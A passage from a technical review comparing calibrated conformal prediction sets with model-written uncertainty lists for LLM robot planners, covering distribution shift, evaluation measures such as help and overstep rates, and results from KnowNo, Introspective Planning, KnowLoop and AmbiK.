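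As a remedy, they also tested a filter that rejects unfamiliar instructions before translation. It rejects an instruction whose embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, is unusually far from those of known examples compared with calibration instructions. The filter should reject at most 5% of ordinary instructions. On the hardest instructions, it rejected 25% and reduced the share of wrong formulas accepted from 12.3% to 7.6%. When the hardest instructions were used for calibration and medium ones for testing, it rejected under 3% and the share stayed at 15.1%.

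A robot could use the same filter to decide when to ask, but the filter would need a description of the scene as well as the instruction. Given only the instruction, it would accept "place the bowl in the microwave" regardless of what was in the kitchen.

The papers on HERACLEs and S-ATLAS suggest another remedy, robust conformal prediction, but don't test it. The user sets a limit on how far the new distribution may be from the old one and calibrates for the worst case within that limit. For example, if no event's probability changes by more than five percentage points, coverage can't drop by more than five points, so calibrating for 90% guarantees 85%. The limit is hard to choose because nobody knows how different a new home is before collecting data there.

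A verbalised set offers no special protection against these shifts. It might happen to tolerate a small one, because tied confidences often push coverage well above the target, but this excess coverage also means the user has to answer extra questions even before any shift occurs.

### A changed model or prompt

A threshold is calibrated for one model and one prompt, so changing either requires a new threshold. Changing the prompt is probably riskier for written confidences than for token probabilities, because written confidences are very sensitive to the prompt's wording. If the possible actions are fixed, as in HERACLEs, the user can keep the old labels and only has to run the new model on the calibration tasks. In KnowNo the model writes the options, so a new model may produce different ones, which someone then has to label.

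Companies can also update a hosted model without the user noticing. Regularly repeating some calibration tasks and comparing the new scores with the old ones would detect large changes in either kind of set.

### Perception errors

If the object detector misses the plastic bowl, the prompt mentions only the metal one. The model may then assign almost all the probability to the wrong action, so that the set contains only that action. KnowNo's guarantee does not cover such cases because it assumes that the text is correct, and Ren and colleagues leave the detector's uncertainty to future work.

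Calibration can partly fix this if the calibration tasks go through the same detector that the robot will use and a person who can see the real scene labels them. The scores then reflect the detector's mistakes. In the bowl example, the right label would be "an option not listed here". Its low probability would give the case a bad score, and enough cases like this would lower the cut-off until the robot asked more often. This restores the guarantee for homes where the detector makes similar mistakes. A written set would need the same calibration, because the model can't name a bowl that the detector never reported, though its reasoning might include a note that the description seems incomplete.

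### Mistaken human answers

People misread questions, press the wrong button or forget which bowl is safe. If they answer a share h of the robot's questions wrongly, a task with one decision succeeds with probability of at least

1 − ε − h × help rate

With ε = 0.15, a help rate of 67% and h = 0.05, the guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to about 82%. For a task with several steps, the average number of questions per task replaces the help rate, so the loss can be much larger. An early wrong answer also puts the robot in a situation that the calibration tasks didn't include, as Wang and colleagues point out for S-ATLAS.

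The papers on KnowNo and HERACLEs both propose including human error in the calibration, but neither tests this. A user who knew the error rate could compensate by choosing a smaller ε, but this would make the sets larger and the questions more frequent, giving people more chances to answer wrongly. The same formula applies to probability sets and verbalised sets, so at equal coverage the method that leads to more questions loses more to human error.

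## Measures used to judge sets in robot tasks

Suppose a person who wants a Coke tells a robot to "bring me that soda" when there is a Coke, a Sprite and an apple on the counter. The instruction fits the Sprite just as well. A planner might return {Coke}, {Coke, Sprite} or {Coke, Sprite, apple}, and all three sets count as successes because they contain the Coke. But with the first set the robot doesn't ask which soda the person wants, though it should, and with the third it includes the apple as an option even though an apple isn't a soda.

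In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) use a similar example to argue that the usual measures, success rate and help rate, miss important errors. They also argue that a low help rate isn't always good, because a robot should ask when an instruction is ambiguous. The table lists the usual measures and the six they added. C is the prediction set, z is the option the person intends, and G is the set of valid options, meaning those that fit the instruction and are safe. In the soda example, z is the Coke and G is {Coke, Sprite}.

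| Measure | Formula | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of tasks with z in C | The intended option is missing |
| Set size | Average number of options in C | The set rules out too little |
| Help rate | Share of tasks with more than one option in C | Many questions, needed or not |
| Exact-set rate | Share of tasks with C = G | Any missing or extra option |
| Non-compliant contamination | Share of sets with an option that doesn't fit the instruction | Irrelevant options in the question |
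| Unsafe contamination | Share of sets with an unsafe option | Dangerous options in the question |
| Over-ask rate | Unambiguous tasks where the robot is uncertain / all unambiguous tasks | Needless questions |
| Overstep rate | Tasks where the robot is certain but wrong / all tasks where it is certain | Wrong actions taken without asking |
| Unsafe rate | Share of tasks where the robot is certain of an unsafe action | Dangerous actions taken without asking |

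Papers on conformal planners still tend to present set size and help rate first, as Wang and colleagues do for CoFineLLM. For tasks with several steps, the help rate can mean the share of steps at which the robot asks for help or the share of tasks in which it asks at least once. In a food-sorting test by Ren and colleagues, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, close to the 93% expected for three independent steps (1 − 0.42³ ≈ 0.93).

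The overstep rate can mislead because its denominator, the number of tasks in which the robot acts alone, differs between robots. Suppose one robot acts alone in 20 of 200 tasks and is wrong in 6, while another acts alone in 100 of 200 and is wrong in 20. The first has the higher overstep rate, 30% against 20%, although it made far fewer mistakes. Dividing by all 200 tasks gives 3% and 10%, which is more useful to someone who lives with the robot.

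A set's score depends on how the tasks are labelled as much as on the formulas. Liang and colleagues label the choice between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave as unambiguous, since only the plastic one is safe. Under their labels, KnowNo's set of both bowls is a success but also an over-ask with unsafe contamination. Ren and colleagues present asking which bowl to use as the right behaviour, but these labels make it an error. It is a much smaller error than microwaving the metal bowl, which would count towards the unsafe rate.

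Some of the published figures don't fit these definitions. An exact set can't contain an option that doesn't fit the instruction, so the exact-set rate and non-compliant contamination can't total more than 100%. For one method in Liang and colleagues' tables, they total 103.5%. In another table, the same method has an over-ask rate of zero and a help rate of 67.5%. The over-ask rates in that table imply that 78 of the 200 tasks were unambiguous, so a method that never over-asks could have a help rate of at most 61%. These inconsistencies are a reason not to read much into small differences on these measures.

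### Measures from the AmbiK benchmark

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested planners on 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one ambiguous and one clear in each pair. To resolve the ambiguity, the robot needs the person's preferences in 42% of pairs, common sense in 42.5% and safety knowledge in 15.5%. It should ask only about preferences. The benchmark has four measures besides the help rate.

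**Intent coverage rate** is the fraction of keywords from the person's intent that appear in the prediction set. For example, if the person wants honey in the glass container, the keyword is "glass". Unlike the success rate, this measure gives partial credit. It can also give credit for a wrong option, since "put the glass container in the fridge" also contains "glass".

**Correct help rate** is the share of tasks in which the robot correctly decides whether to ask for help. It reveals both missed and needless questions only if results are reported separately for each type of task, as Ivanova and colleagues do, because a robot that never asks would score 79% over the whole dataset. The measure also counts a needless question about safety as heavily as any other needless question, although Ivanova and colleagues consider needless safety questions less undesirable.

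**Set-size correctness** measures the overlap between the prediction set and the true set:

set-size correctness = |C ∩ G| / |C ∪ G|

This measure applies only to preferences between objects. Despite its name, it compares the members of sets as well as their sizes. In the soda example, {Sprite, apple} has the right size but scores 1/3. Angelopoulos and Bates use the same abbreviation, SSC, for size-stratified coverage, which is the lowest coverage found in any group when sets are grouped by size.

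**Ambiguity differentiation** is the share of pairs in which the ambiguous version gets a larger set than the clear one, provided the clear version's set isn't empty. It shows whether a planner responds to ambiguity, but it conflicts with the correct help rate. A robot with a perfect correct help rate would return one option for both versions of every common-sense and safety pair, so its ambiguity differentiation would be 42%. A planner that picked set sizes from one to five at random would reach 40%.

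### The soda example on every measure

The table shows the measures for the three sets. A dash means the task isn't in that measure's denominator. The last row assumes that the clear instruction, "bring me the Coke", gives {Coke}.

| Measure | {Coke} | {Coke, Sprite} | {Coke, Sprite, apple} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | yes | yes | yes |
| Set size | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Asks for help | no | yes | yes |
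| Exact set | no | yes | no |
| Non-compliant contamination | no | no | yes |
| Unsafe contamination or action | no | no | no |
| Over-ask | – | – | – |
| Overstep | no | – | – |
| Intent coverage (keyword "Coke") | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct help | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set-size correctness | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ambiguity differentiation | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The planner that returned {Coke} was lucky. If half the people who give this instruction want the Sprite, always returning {Coke} gives a success rate of 50% and an overstep rate of 50%, so both measures reveal the problem over many tasks. Including the apple never affects the success rate, and it doesn't affect the help rate here because the robot would have asked anyway. The extra option may not matter much, since the person can just say "the Coke". An unsafe extra option is more worrying because someone might choose it by mistake.

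### Why the choice of measure can decide the winner

KnowNo calibrates its sets only to include one correct option at the target rate, while the exact-set rate measures how often a set lists every valid option and no others.

Suppose the model gives the Coke a probability of 0.75, the Sprite 0.20 and the apple 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.21 the set is {Coke}, and with a cut-off of 0.04 it contains all three. Only a cut-off above 0.05 and no higher than 0.20 gives the exact set, {Coke, Sprite}. The right range will be different for another instruction, so a single cut-off can reach its coverage target while producing few exact sets.

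A verbalised set has an advantage on this measure. For Prompt Set, Ren and colleagues asked the model which options were "possibly correct" and included examples of such lists in the prompt, which is close to asking for G directly. For example, a written list might be exact in 75 of 100 tasks and contain the intended option in 80, while a conformal set might be exact in 40 and contain it in 86. The written list scores higher on exact sets, but only the conformal set meets an 85% success target. Ren and colleagues compared methods partly by how far each success rate was from the target, which favours a calibrated method as clearly as counting exact sets favours a verbalised one.

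The person doesn't always need an exact set. If they would be happy with any of several drinks, listing them all makes the robot ask a needless question.

Liang and colleagues also tried to calibrate for the whole list of valid options, G. The model scores every subset of the options by how likely it is to be exactly G, and the software keeps the subsets that score above a calibrated cut-off. Five options have 32 subsets, including the empty one. The resulting collection of lists, such as {Coke} and {Coke, Sprite}, includes the true list at the target rate, but the robot still has to decide what to do with the collection. They found the results too conservative and less effective than ordinary calibration on a single option.

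### Testing a coverage claim

If true coverage is c and a test has m independent tasks, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√(c(1 − c)/m)

If true coverage is 85%, the standard error of coverage measured on 200 tasks is about 2.5 percentage points, so results between 80% and 90% would not be unusual. Halving the standard error requires 800 tasks.

For a calibrated method, variation between calibration sets adds to the sampling error. With 400 calibration cases and 200 tasks, the total error is about three points. An uncalibrated list has only the sampling error.

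Measured coverage should be compared with 1 − ε, the level used in calibration. Designers who calibrate at ε = 0.11 to be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage should see about 89% on average. A result of 84% is close to the 85% target but nearly two standard deviations below the expected 89%.

Measures that use only some of the tasks are noisier. If a robot acts alone in 50 tasks and is wrong in 10 of them, its overstep rate is 20%, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Rare events need even more care, because a robot that takes no unsafe action in 200 tasks could still have a true unsafe rate as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

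Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeating the test with many random splits of the data into calibration and test cases. This takes little computation because the software can store the scores and reuse them for each split without calling the model again. They also recommend a histogram of set sizes, which shows how much the sizes vary from case to case.

Repeated random splits are a good check on the software but weak evidence about the robot. The rank argument applies to any fixed pool of cases split at random, wherever the cases came from. If average coverage over many splits differs from the value the argument predicts, the likely cause is ties or a bug. If the two match, coverage could still fail in another kitchen, and testing that requires new tasks from that kitchen.

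### Comparing methods fairly

A method can always raise its success rate by returning larger sets and asking for help more often. A fair comparison therefore measures which method has the lower help rate at the same success rate, or the higher success rate at the same help rate.

Setting the same ε for every method doesn't ensure that they fail equally often. In the food-sorting test, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options until their uncalibrated probabilities total 1 − ε. With ε at 0.25 for both, Simple Set would have asked for help at 87% of steps. They instead raised Simple Set's ε to 0.42, where its plans failed as often as KnowNo's in simulation, and compared the help rates there. They also plotted success against help for a range of error levels, which shows whether one method is better across the whole range or only part of it.

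Prompt Set has no ε, so it is a single point on such a plot. Comparing it with a calibrated method requires adjusting the calibrated method until both have the same success rate or the same help rate. Both should also use the same model and the same candidate options, or the comparison will partly measure which list of options is better.

Running both methods on the same tasks reduces the noise in the comparison. With 200 separate tasks for each method and success rates near 85%, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 3.6 points. If both methods run on the same 200 tasks and their outcomes differ on 20 of them, the standard error is about 2.2 points. Breaking the results down by task type and by step also helps. Lin and colleagues found that averaging over whole tasks could hide overconfidence that appeared only at later steps.

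When two methods can't be matched, comparing them requires a weight for each kind of error. Suppose one robot succeeds in 90% of tasks and asks for help in 70%, while another succeeds in 85% and asks in 55%. Per 100 tasks, the first has 5 fewer failures but asks 15 more questions, so it is better if one failure is worse than three questions.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, does this for robots that can also refuse an instruction, and measures the average cost per instruction:

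| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Derner argues that a conformal guarantee applies to sets of labels, not to the cost of the resulting actions. In the soda example, {Coke} costs 5 even though the guess was right, because the robot should have asked. The other two sets cost 0, so this measure also fails to detect the apple. The costs reflect the operator's preferences, and a different table could change which method performs best. Derner therefore repeated the analysis with ten other cost tables, including one that raised the cost of executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100.

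## Experiments comparing the two constructions on robot tasks

Four studies of robot tasks have compared a language model's written statements about its own uncertainty with its token probabilities. Three of them, from 2023 and 2024, are now of historical interest because their models are several generations old. The fourth, from 2025, used models of about the same age. None of the four calibrated the written answers on held-out examples, and their results disagree.

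### A bare list from PaLM-2L

Ren and colleagues ran the first comparison in 2023, with PaLM-2L and the simulated robot arm that moves blocks and bowls. Each task had one decision, and there were 200 trials for each method with each of the three kinds of vague instruction (attribute, numeric and spatial). They compared KnowNo with five simpler methods:

- Prompt Set had the model write a bare list of letters, from the same kind of options as KnowNo.
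- Binary had the model write one action and then label it "Certain" or "Uncertain".
- Simple Set added options until their uncalibrated probabilities passed 1 − ε.
- Ensemble Set did the same with frequencies, counting how often the model chose each letter in 20 runs with different worked examples in the prompt.
- No Help always carried out the top option.

KnowNo's success rates stayed closest overall to the 85% target. The other methods' rates moved further from it as the instructions became vaguer. Of the methods that returned sets, Prompt Set had the worst balance between success and the number of questions asked, and it succeeded in only 35% of trials with vague directions.

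That is close to what guessing would achieve. "Next to the green bowl" could mean any of four sides, and "lateral to" could mean either of two. Picking one possible side at random would succeed roughly 30% to 40% of the time, depending on how often each phrase came up. The written lists must therefore have been too short or contained the wrong sides. Both worked examples printed in the paper concern object names, where usually only one option is right. If the prompt for directions used the same examples, they may have taught the model to write short lists.

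Prompt Set has no error level to adjust. Better examples in the prompt might have helped, but the paper reports only one version of it. Ren and colleagues also tried fine-tuning GPT-3 to write better sets and certainty labels, but the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was very low, and it overfitted even with thousands of training examples.

The lack of token probabilities was only part of the problem. Binary did well at some success levels, although it gives the person no options to choose from. Ensemble Set, which used only the letters the model chose, reached high success with few questions at loose error levels. It stopped improving at stricter levels because the right letter sometimes never appeared in 20 runs. It also needed 20 times as much computation.

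### Calibrated probability sets on real robots

Ren and colleagues left Prompt Set out of their hardware experiments because it could miss the target success rate. They instead compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which uses the same letter probabilities. In the food-sorting task, the robot had to put three toy items on the right plates after seeing only some of the person's preferences. The kitchen task had one decision per instruction.

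| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Average set size | Decisions with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help 14 percentage points less often in both tasks, with nearly the same success rate. The food-sorting figures come from 50 trials per method, so the two-point gap in completion rate amounts to one trial.

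Ren and colleagues matched the two methods' failure rates in simulation, so the comparison measures only the difference between a single probability cut-off and a running total, not the benefit of a coverage guarantee. A user of Simple Set would still have had to find the right ε by trial and error, and it was far from the nominal error level. In the kitchen, Simple Set needed ε = 0.24 to match KnowNo's failure rate at ε = 0.15.

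A third robot had two arms, each able to reach only part of the table, and every instruction it received was ambiguous. With an 85% target, KnowNo planned correctly in 84% of cases and asked for help in 92%. In ten real trials, it succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times.

### A written list from GPT-4 Turbo

A year later, Liang and colleagues ran Prompt Set with a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and got a different result from the comparison. They added ovens, grills, electronic devices and trays of various materials to the kitchen scenarios so that more instructions had both a safe and an unsafe reading. They calibrated on 400 tasks and tested on 200, with a target of 85%. All figures in the table are percentages.

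| Method | Success | Help rate | Exact set | Over-ask | Overstep | Non-compliant option in set | Unsafe option in set | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 51.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt Set | 82.5 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Prompt Set with reasoning | 87.5 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 10.3 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 88.0 | 65.0 | 81.5 | 2.6 | 26.1 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
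| Auto-CoT | 85.5 | 62.5 | 77.5 | 1.3 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 58.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 27.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Introspective planning, written list | 96.5 | 67.5 | 93.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Prompt Set listed exactly the valid options almost twice as often as KnowNo, with nearly the same success rate. The gap in exact sets was 36 percentage points on 200 tasks, far too large to be chance, though the two-point difference in success could easily be chance. The paper's text gives the improvement in exact sets as 19.5%, which doesn't match its table. KnowNo asked a needless question on about 40 of the 78 unambiguous tasks, while Prompt Set did so on about three.

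When Prompt Set made an error, the robot was more likely to have acted without asking for help. The two methods had about the same overstep rate, but Prompt Set acted without asking on more tasks. Multiplying each overstep rate by the share of tasks without a question gives wrong unassisted actions in about 13% of all tasks for Prompt Set and 8% for KnowNo. KnowNo failed about as often in total, but in roughly half of its failures the robot asked first, so the person could stop it.

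### How the result changes with the model and the tasks

Liang and colleagues also ran both methods on the ordinary kitchen tasks, with the older GPT-3.5, and on a separate collection of safety-critical scenarios. Each pair of figures below lists Prompt Set first, then KnowNo.

| Model | Tasks | Success | Help rate | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Kitchen | 77.0% / 83.0% | 70.0% / 74.5% | 44.5% / 25.0% |
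| GPT-3.5 | Kitchen with more safety cases | 69.5% / 84.5% | 57.0% / 94.0% | 47.0% / 10.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Kitchen | 90.0% / 83.0% | 65.5% / 72.0% | 76.0% / 37.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Kitchen with more safety cases | 82.5% / 84.5% | 63.0% / 77.5% | 73.5% / 37.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Safety-critical only | 55.0% / 83.0% | 43.0% / 78.0% | 54.0% / 22.0% |

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo raised Prompt Set's success rate by 13 points on both kitchen collections. KnowNo's success rate stayed the same, as calibration is meant to ensure, and its number of questions fell instead. On the ordinary kitchen tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, Prompt Set had more successes and fewer questions than KnowNo, so no weighting of failures against questions would favour KnowNo there.

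The safety-critical row shows the risk of relying on an uncalibrated list. With the same model, Prompt Set succeeded in 82.5% of mixed tasks but only 55% of safety-critical ones, where it also asked fewer questions. These scenarios included requests that are unsafe whatever the robot does, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. KnowNo succeeded in 83%, but 64% of its sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 31% for Prompt Set. It succeeded largely by asking the person to choose from the list, and relied on them not to choose the dangerous option.

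With GPT-3.5, Liang and colleagues also tested both methods on 100 tasks with new objects and instructions. KnowNo's success rate fell from 83% to 80% and Prompt Set's from 77% to 73%. Each figure on the new tasks has a standard error of about four points, so both drops could be due to chance. KnowNo's help rate rose from 74.5% to 86%, as one would want on unfamiliar tasks, while Prompt Set's fell from 70% to 64%.

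### Retrieved reasoning

The best model-written lists came from introspective planning, which Liang and colleagues proposed. The model is first shown 400 tasks with their valid options, and for each task it writes an explanation of why those options are valid. The software stores these explanations. When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three stored tasks with the most similar instructions and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new task and writes its list.

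The human labels seem to matter more than the retrieval. Retrieval-Q-CoT also retrieves reasoning for similar tasks, but the model produced that reasoning without being given the answers. The method's exact set rate was 81.5%, compared with 93.0% for introspective planning. Liang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in the stored reasoning. On safety-critical scenarios, adding a reasoning step without stored examples to Prompt Set lowered its success rate from 55% to 47%, while introspective planning reached 93%. In tests with GPT-3.5, most of the benefit came from the first 100 to 200 stored examples. Introspective planning cost $9.80 for the kitchen tasks with GPT-4, about twice KnowNo's $4.80.

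Introspective planning therefore needs about as many labelled examples as conformal prediction. Prompt Set needs only the few in its prompt, so the 93% isn't evidence about lists that need no preparation.

The conformal version adds a step after the same reasoning, in which the model chooses the most correct option and the software builds a set from the probabilities of the letters. It succeeded in 87.5% of tasks, compared with 96.5% for the written list. Much of this gap comes from the target, since a method calibrated to succeed in 85% of tasks should not reach 96.5%. The drop in exact sets from 93.0% to 58.0% is harder to attribute to the target. Equally valid options have to split the probability between their letters, and the reasoning can shift more of it to one of them.

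Written lists this good need not involve the trade-off that Liang and colleagues describe, in which the written list is more accurate but has no guarantee. Suppose the lists contained the intended option in 386 of 400 fresh calibration tasks, or 96.5%. With the 0-or-1 score for bare lists, a 95% target requires the 381st smallest score, which is 0, so the lists would stay unchanged and gain a 95% coverage guarantee. A Prompt Set that covered only 82.5% of its calibration tasks would have missed the 85% target, and its sets would have grown to include every option.

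The calibration tasks would have to be separate from the stored examples. Otherwise retrieval could return a calibration task's own answer, and that task would score better than a new one would. The paper describes a dataset of 400 "calibration or training" examples, so its own conformal version may have had this problem. There is no clear sign of it in the success rates, which were between 83% and 87.5% in the four main tests, with a target of 85%.

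### Stated confidence in failure detection

A model may be good at writing a list and bad at stating its confidence, or the reverse. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners*, tested stated confidence in a system called KnowLoop. After each action, a model that takes images and text judges from a picture of the table whether the action worked. If the model is too uncertain, the robot asks a person to judge.

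The dataset had 142 samples from five tasks, such as putting a sponge in a drawer, with 72 successes and 70 failures. The experiments used LLaVA, an open model, because GPT-4V's interface didn't provide token probabilities. One prompt asked whether the scene matched the expected result, another asked the same after an analysis of where the objects were, and a third had the model choose the next action from the plan. With the third prompt, choosing the planned next step counted as a judgement that the previous action had succeeded.

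For each prompt, Zheng and colleagues compared the probability of the answer's token, the entropy of the token probabilities and the confidence the model stated as a percentage. The selective score in the table is the average accuracy as the software discards answers, starting with the most uncertain. The calibration score is similar, but the software discards every answer above a given level of uncertainty.

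| Prompt | Uncertainty measure | Accuracy | Calibration score | Selective score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with expected result | Token probability | 57.5% | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| | Entropy | 57.5% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| | Stated confidence | 57.1% | – | 0.44 |
| Analyse positions first | Token probability | 66.0% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| | Entropy | 66.0% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | Stated confidence | 59.0% | – | 0.50 |
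| Choose next action | Token probability | 29.2% | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| | Entropy | 29.2% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| | Stated confidence | 3.2% | – | 0.04 |

Discarding answers at random would leave the accuracy roughly unchanged, so a useful measure should have a selective score above the accuracy. Token probability and entropy scored 2 to 20 points above it. Stated confidence scored 13 points below it with the first prompt and 9 below with the second, so it was probably worse than discarding answers at random. The model also gave a usable confidence for only 46% to 69% of the samples, depending on the prompt.

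Token probabilities had the smallest advantage, only two points, when the model analysed the scene first. This fits the idea that reasoning makes the final answer's probability less informative, but a two-point difference on 142 samples is weak evidence. LLaVA also judged success poorly. Its accuracy with the first prompt was 57.5%, compared with 51% for answering "success" every time.

Zheng and colleagues then tested the entropy version on a real robot arm, with people moving objects or getting in the way. The robot asked a person for help when entropy was above 0.6, which happened in 22% to 32% of its checks. It completed 70% to 80% of runs on each of three tasks, compared with 10% to 50% when it relied on LLaVA for every check. Giving any quarter of the checks to a person would have produced some of this improvement. But LLaVA was right in 76% to 81% of the checks it still made alone,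 compared with 26% to 58% when it made all of them, so entropy did identify many of the wrong judgements.

The 0.6 threshold was a fixed choice. Conformal prediction is mentioned only as future work, so these results show how well each measure ranks answers, not whether prediction sets achieve a given coverage. The hardware trials didn't include stated confidence.

### AmbiK and longer kitchen instructions

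KnowNo's kitchen scenes have about three objects and simple, one-step instructions. Ivanova and colleagues built AmbiK in 2025 to test planners on harder tasks. They listed more than 750 foods and kitchen items and randomly drew 1,000 scenes from the list, averaging about 23 objects each. A Mistral language model proposed a clear task for each scene. ChatGPT then rewrote the task in three ways, making it ambiguous about the person's preferences, common sense or safety. For example, "pour it into a ceramic mug" became "pour it into a mug" in a scene that also had a glass mug.

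Three human annotators chose one ambiguous version per scene and corrected it where necessary. They chose a safety version whenever it sounded natural, because these were the hardest to collect. The annotators agreed in over 95% of cases. Plans for the finished tasks averaged 7.4 actions.

AmbiK compared three conformal methods with Binary and No Help. KnowNo used letter probabilities, LAP multiplied them by feasibility estimates, and LofreeCP used sampling frequencies. AmbiK did not test Prompt Set, so it has no results for verbalised sets in the strict sense. In Binary, the model writes only one action and a certainty label. The four main models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The experiments used 100 examples for calibration, with an 80% target, and 800 examples for testing.

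The table shows the intent coverage rate, which measures keyword coverage. The first figure in each pair is for clear instructions and the second for instructions that depend on the person's preferences.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.36 / 0.17 |
| LAP | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.13 |
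| LofreeCP | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.29 |
| Binary | 0.69 / 0.34 | 0.69 / 0.33 | 0.87 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.62 |

With the common-sense and safety tasks included, Binary had the highest rate in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and task type. LofreeCP had the highest rate in the other three, all with Llama-2. No conformal method reached 20% on set-size correctness, the overlap between the prediction set and the true set. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that token probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty.

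The planners were also bad at telling ambiguous instructions from clear ones, as the next table, on ambiguity differentiation, shows. Binary produces no sets, so a pair of instructions counted as differentiated if Binary labeled only the ambiguous version "Uncertain".

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| LAP | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
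| LofreeCP | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Binary | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

These figures come from the paper's table, where KnowNo exceeded 10% on this measure with every main model, but the paper's text says that only LofreeCP reached 10%. Binary did worst with three of the four models, although it had the best keyword coverage. It usually wrote a sensible action, but its certainty label rarely reflected the ambiguity.

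### Problems with the AmbiK figures

The size of Binary's lead is hard to believe, because No Help scored 0.00 on keyword coverage with every model and task type. Both methods use the same prompt to produce a single action, and Binary then adds the certainty label. Adding the label doesn't change the action, so the two methods should have had nearly identical coverage. They must have been scored differently, but the paper doesn't explain how.

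The conformal method covered only 9% of the keywords in clear instructions, despite its 80% target. Calibration should bring coverage close to the target however bad the model's probabilities are. Keyword coverage isn't the same as the coverage that calibration controls, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main reason.

One likely cause of the low coverage is that Ivanova and colleagues defined the right answer differently in calibration and in the test. For preference tasks, they counted any object the person might have meant as correct in calibration, such as the ceramic mug or the glass one, but only the object the person did mean in the test. If the person wanted the ceramic mug, a set with just the glass one would pass in calibration and fail in the test. The calibration scores were therefore too good, which made the threshold too strict. This mismatch breaks exchangeability only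 for preference tasks, so it can't explain the low coverage on clear instructions.

Another cause may be that the software used the calibration value q̂ as the minimum probability for including an option, when it should have used 1 − q̂. KnowNo's calibration values were 0.17 with Llama-3, 0.26 with Llama-2 and 1.00 with both GPT models. If the software had used these as nonconformity thresholds, an option would have needed a probability of at least 0.74 with Llama-2, and no set could have had two members. But the robot asked for help on more than half the tasks with Llama-2, so the software seems to have used 0.26 as the minimum probability. With the GPT models, an option would then have needed a probability of almost 1 instead of almost 0, which would explain why the robot never asked for help with them and why its sets contained so little.

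Other figures contradict each other. KnowNo with GPT-3.5 has a reported help rate of zero, which means that no set had more than one member, but it is also reported to have given larger sets to the ambiguous instructions in 27% of pairs. For LAP with GPT-3.5, keyword coverage on clear instructions is 0.02 in one table and 0.41 in another.

Ivanova and colleagues also ran the methods with GPT-3.5 on 300 of KnowNo's own kitchen tasks. KnowNo succeeded in 79% of them, close to the 80% target, but LAP succeeded in only 17% and LofreeCP in 14%. These two results are so far below the calibrated target that the implementation is a more likely cause than the scores. Binary asked for help on 99% of the tasks, so its certainty label was no more useful there than on AmbiK.

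AmbiK's experiments don't show that written certainty labels work better than properly calibrated sets. Its tasks may well be as hard as they look, though, and the low ambiguity differentiation is a reason to worry about how planners handle crowded scenes.

### Why the studies disagree

The first two studies probably conflict mostly because they used different models. Prompt Set's success depended on how well the model could write a list, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote much better lists than GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. PaLM-2L was also an older model. The tasks contributed too, since a vague direction can have four valid readings that the list must include, while many kitchen instructions have one or two.

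Which method did better also depended on the measure, because the exact-set rate counts some sets as errors even though they serve the person well. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the instruction is "Bring me a fruit" and either the apple or the orange on the counter is acceptable. KnowNo's set contained only the apple, which would count as an error because the orange is missing. A written list with both would be exact but would lead to a needless question.

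This can't explain all of Prompt Set's advantage with GPT-4 Turbo, because on the ordinary kitchen tasks Prompt Set also did better on success and help rate, the measures that Ren and colleagues used.

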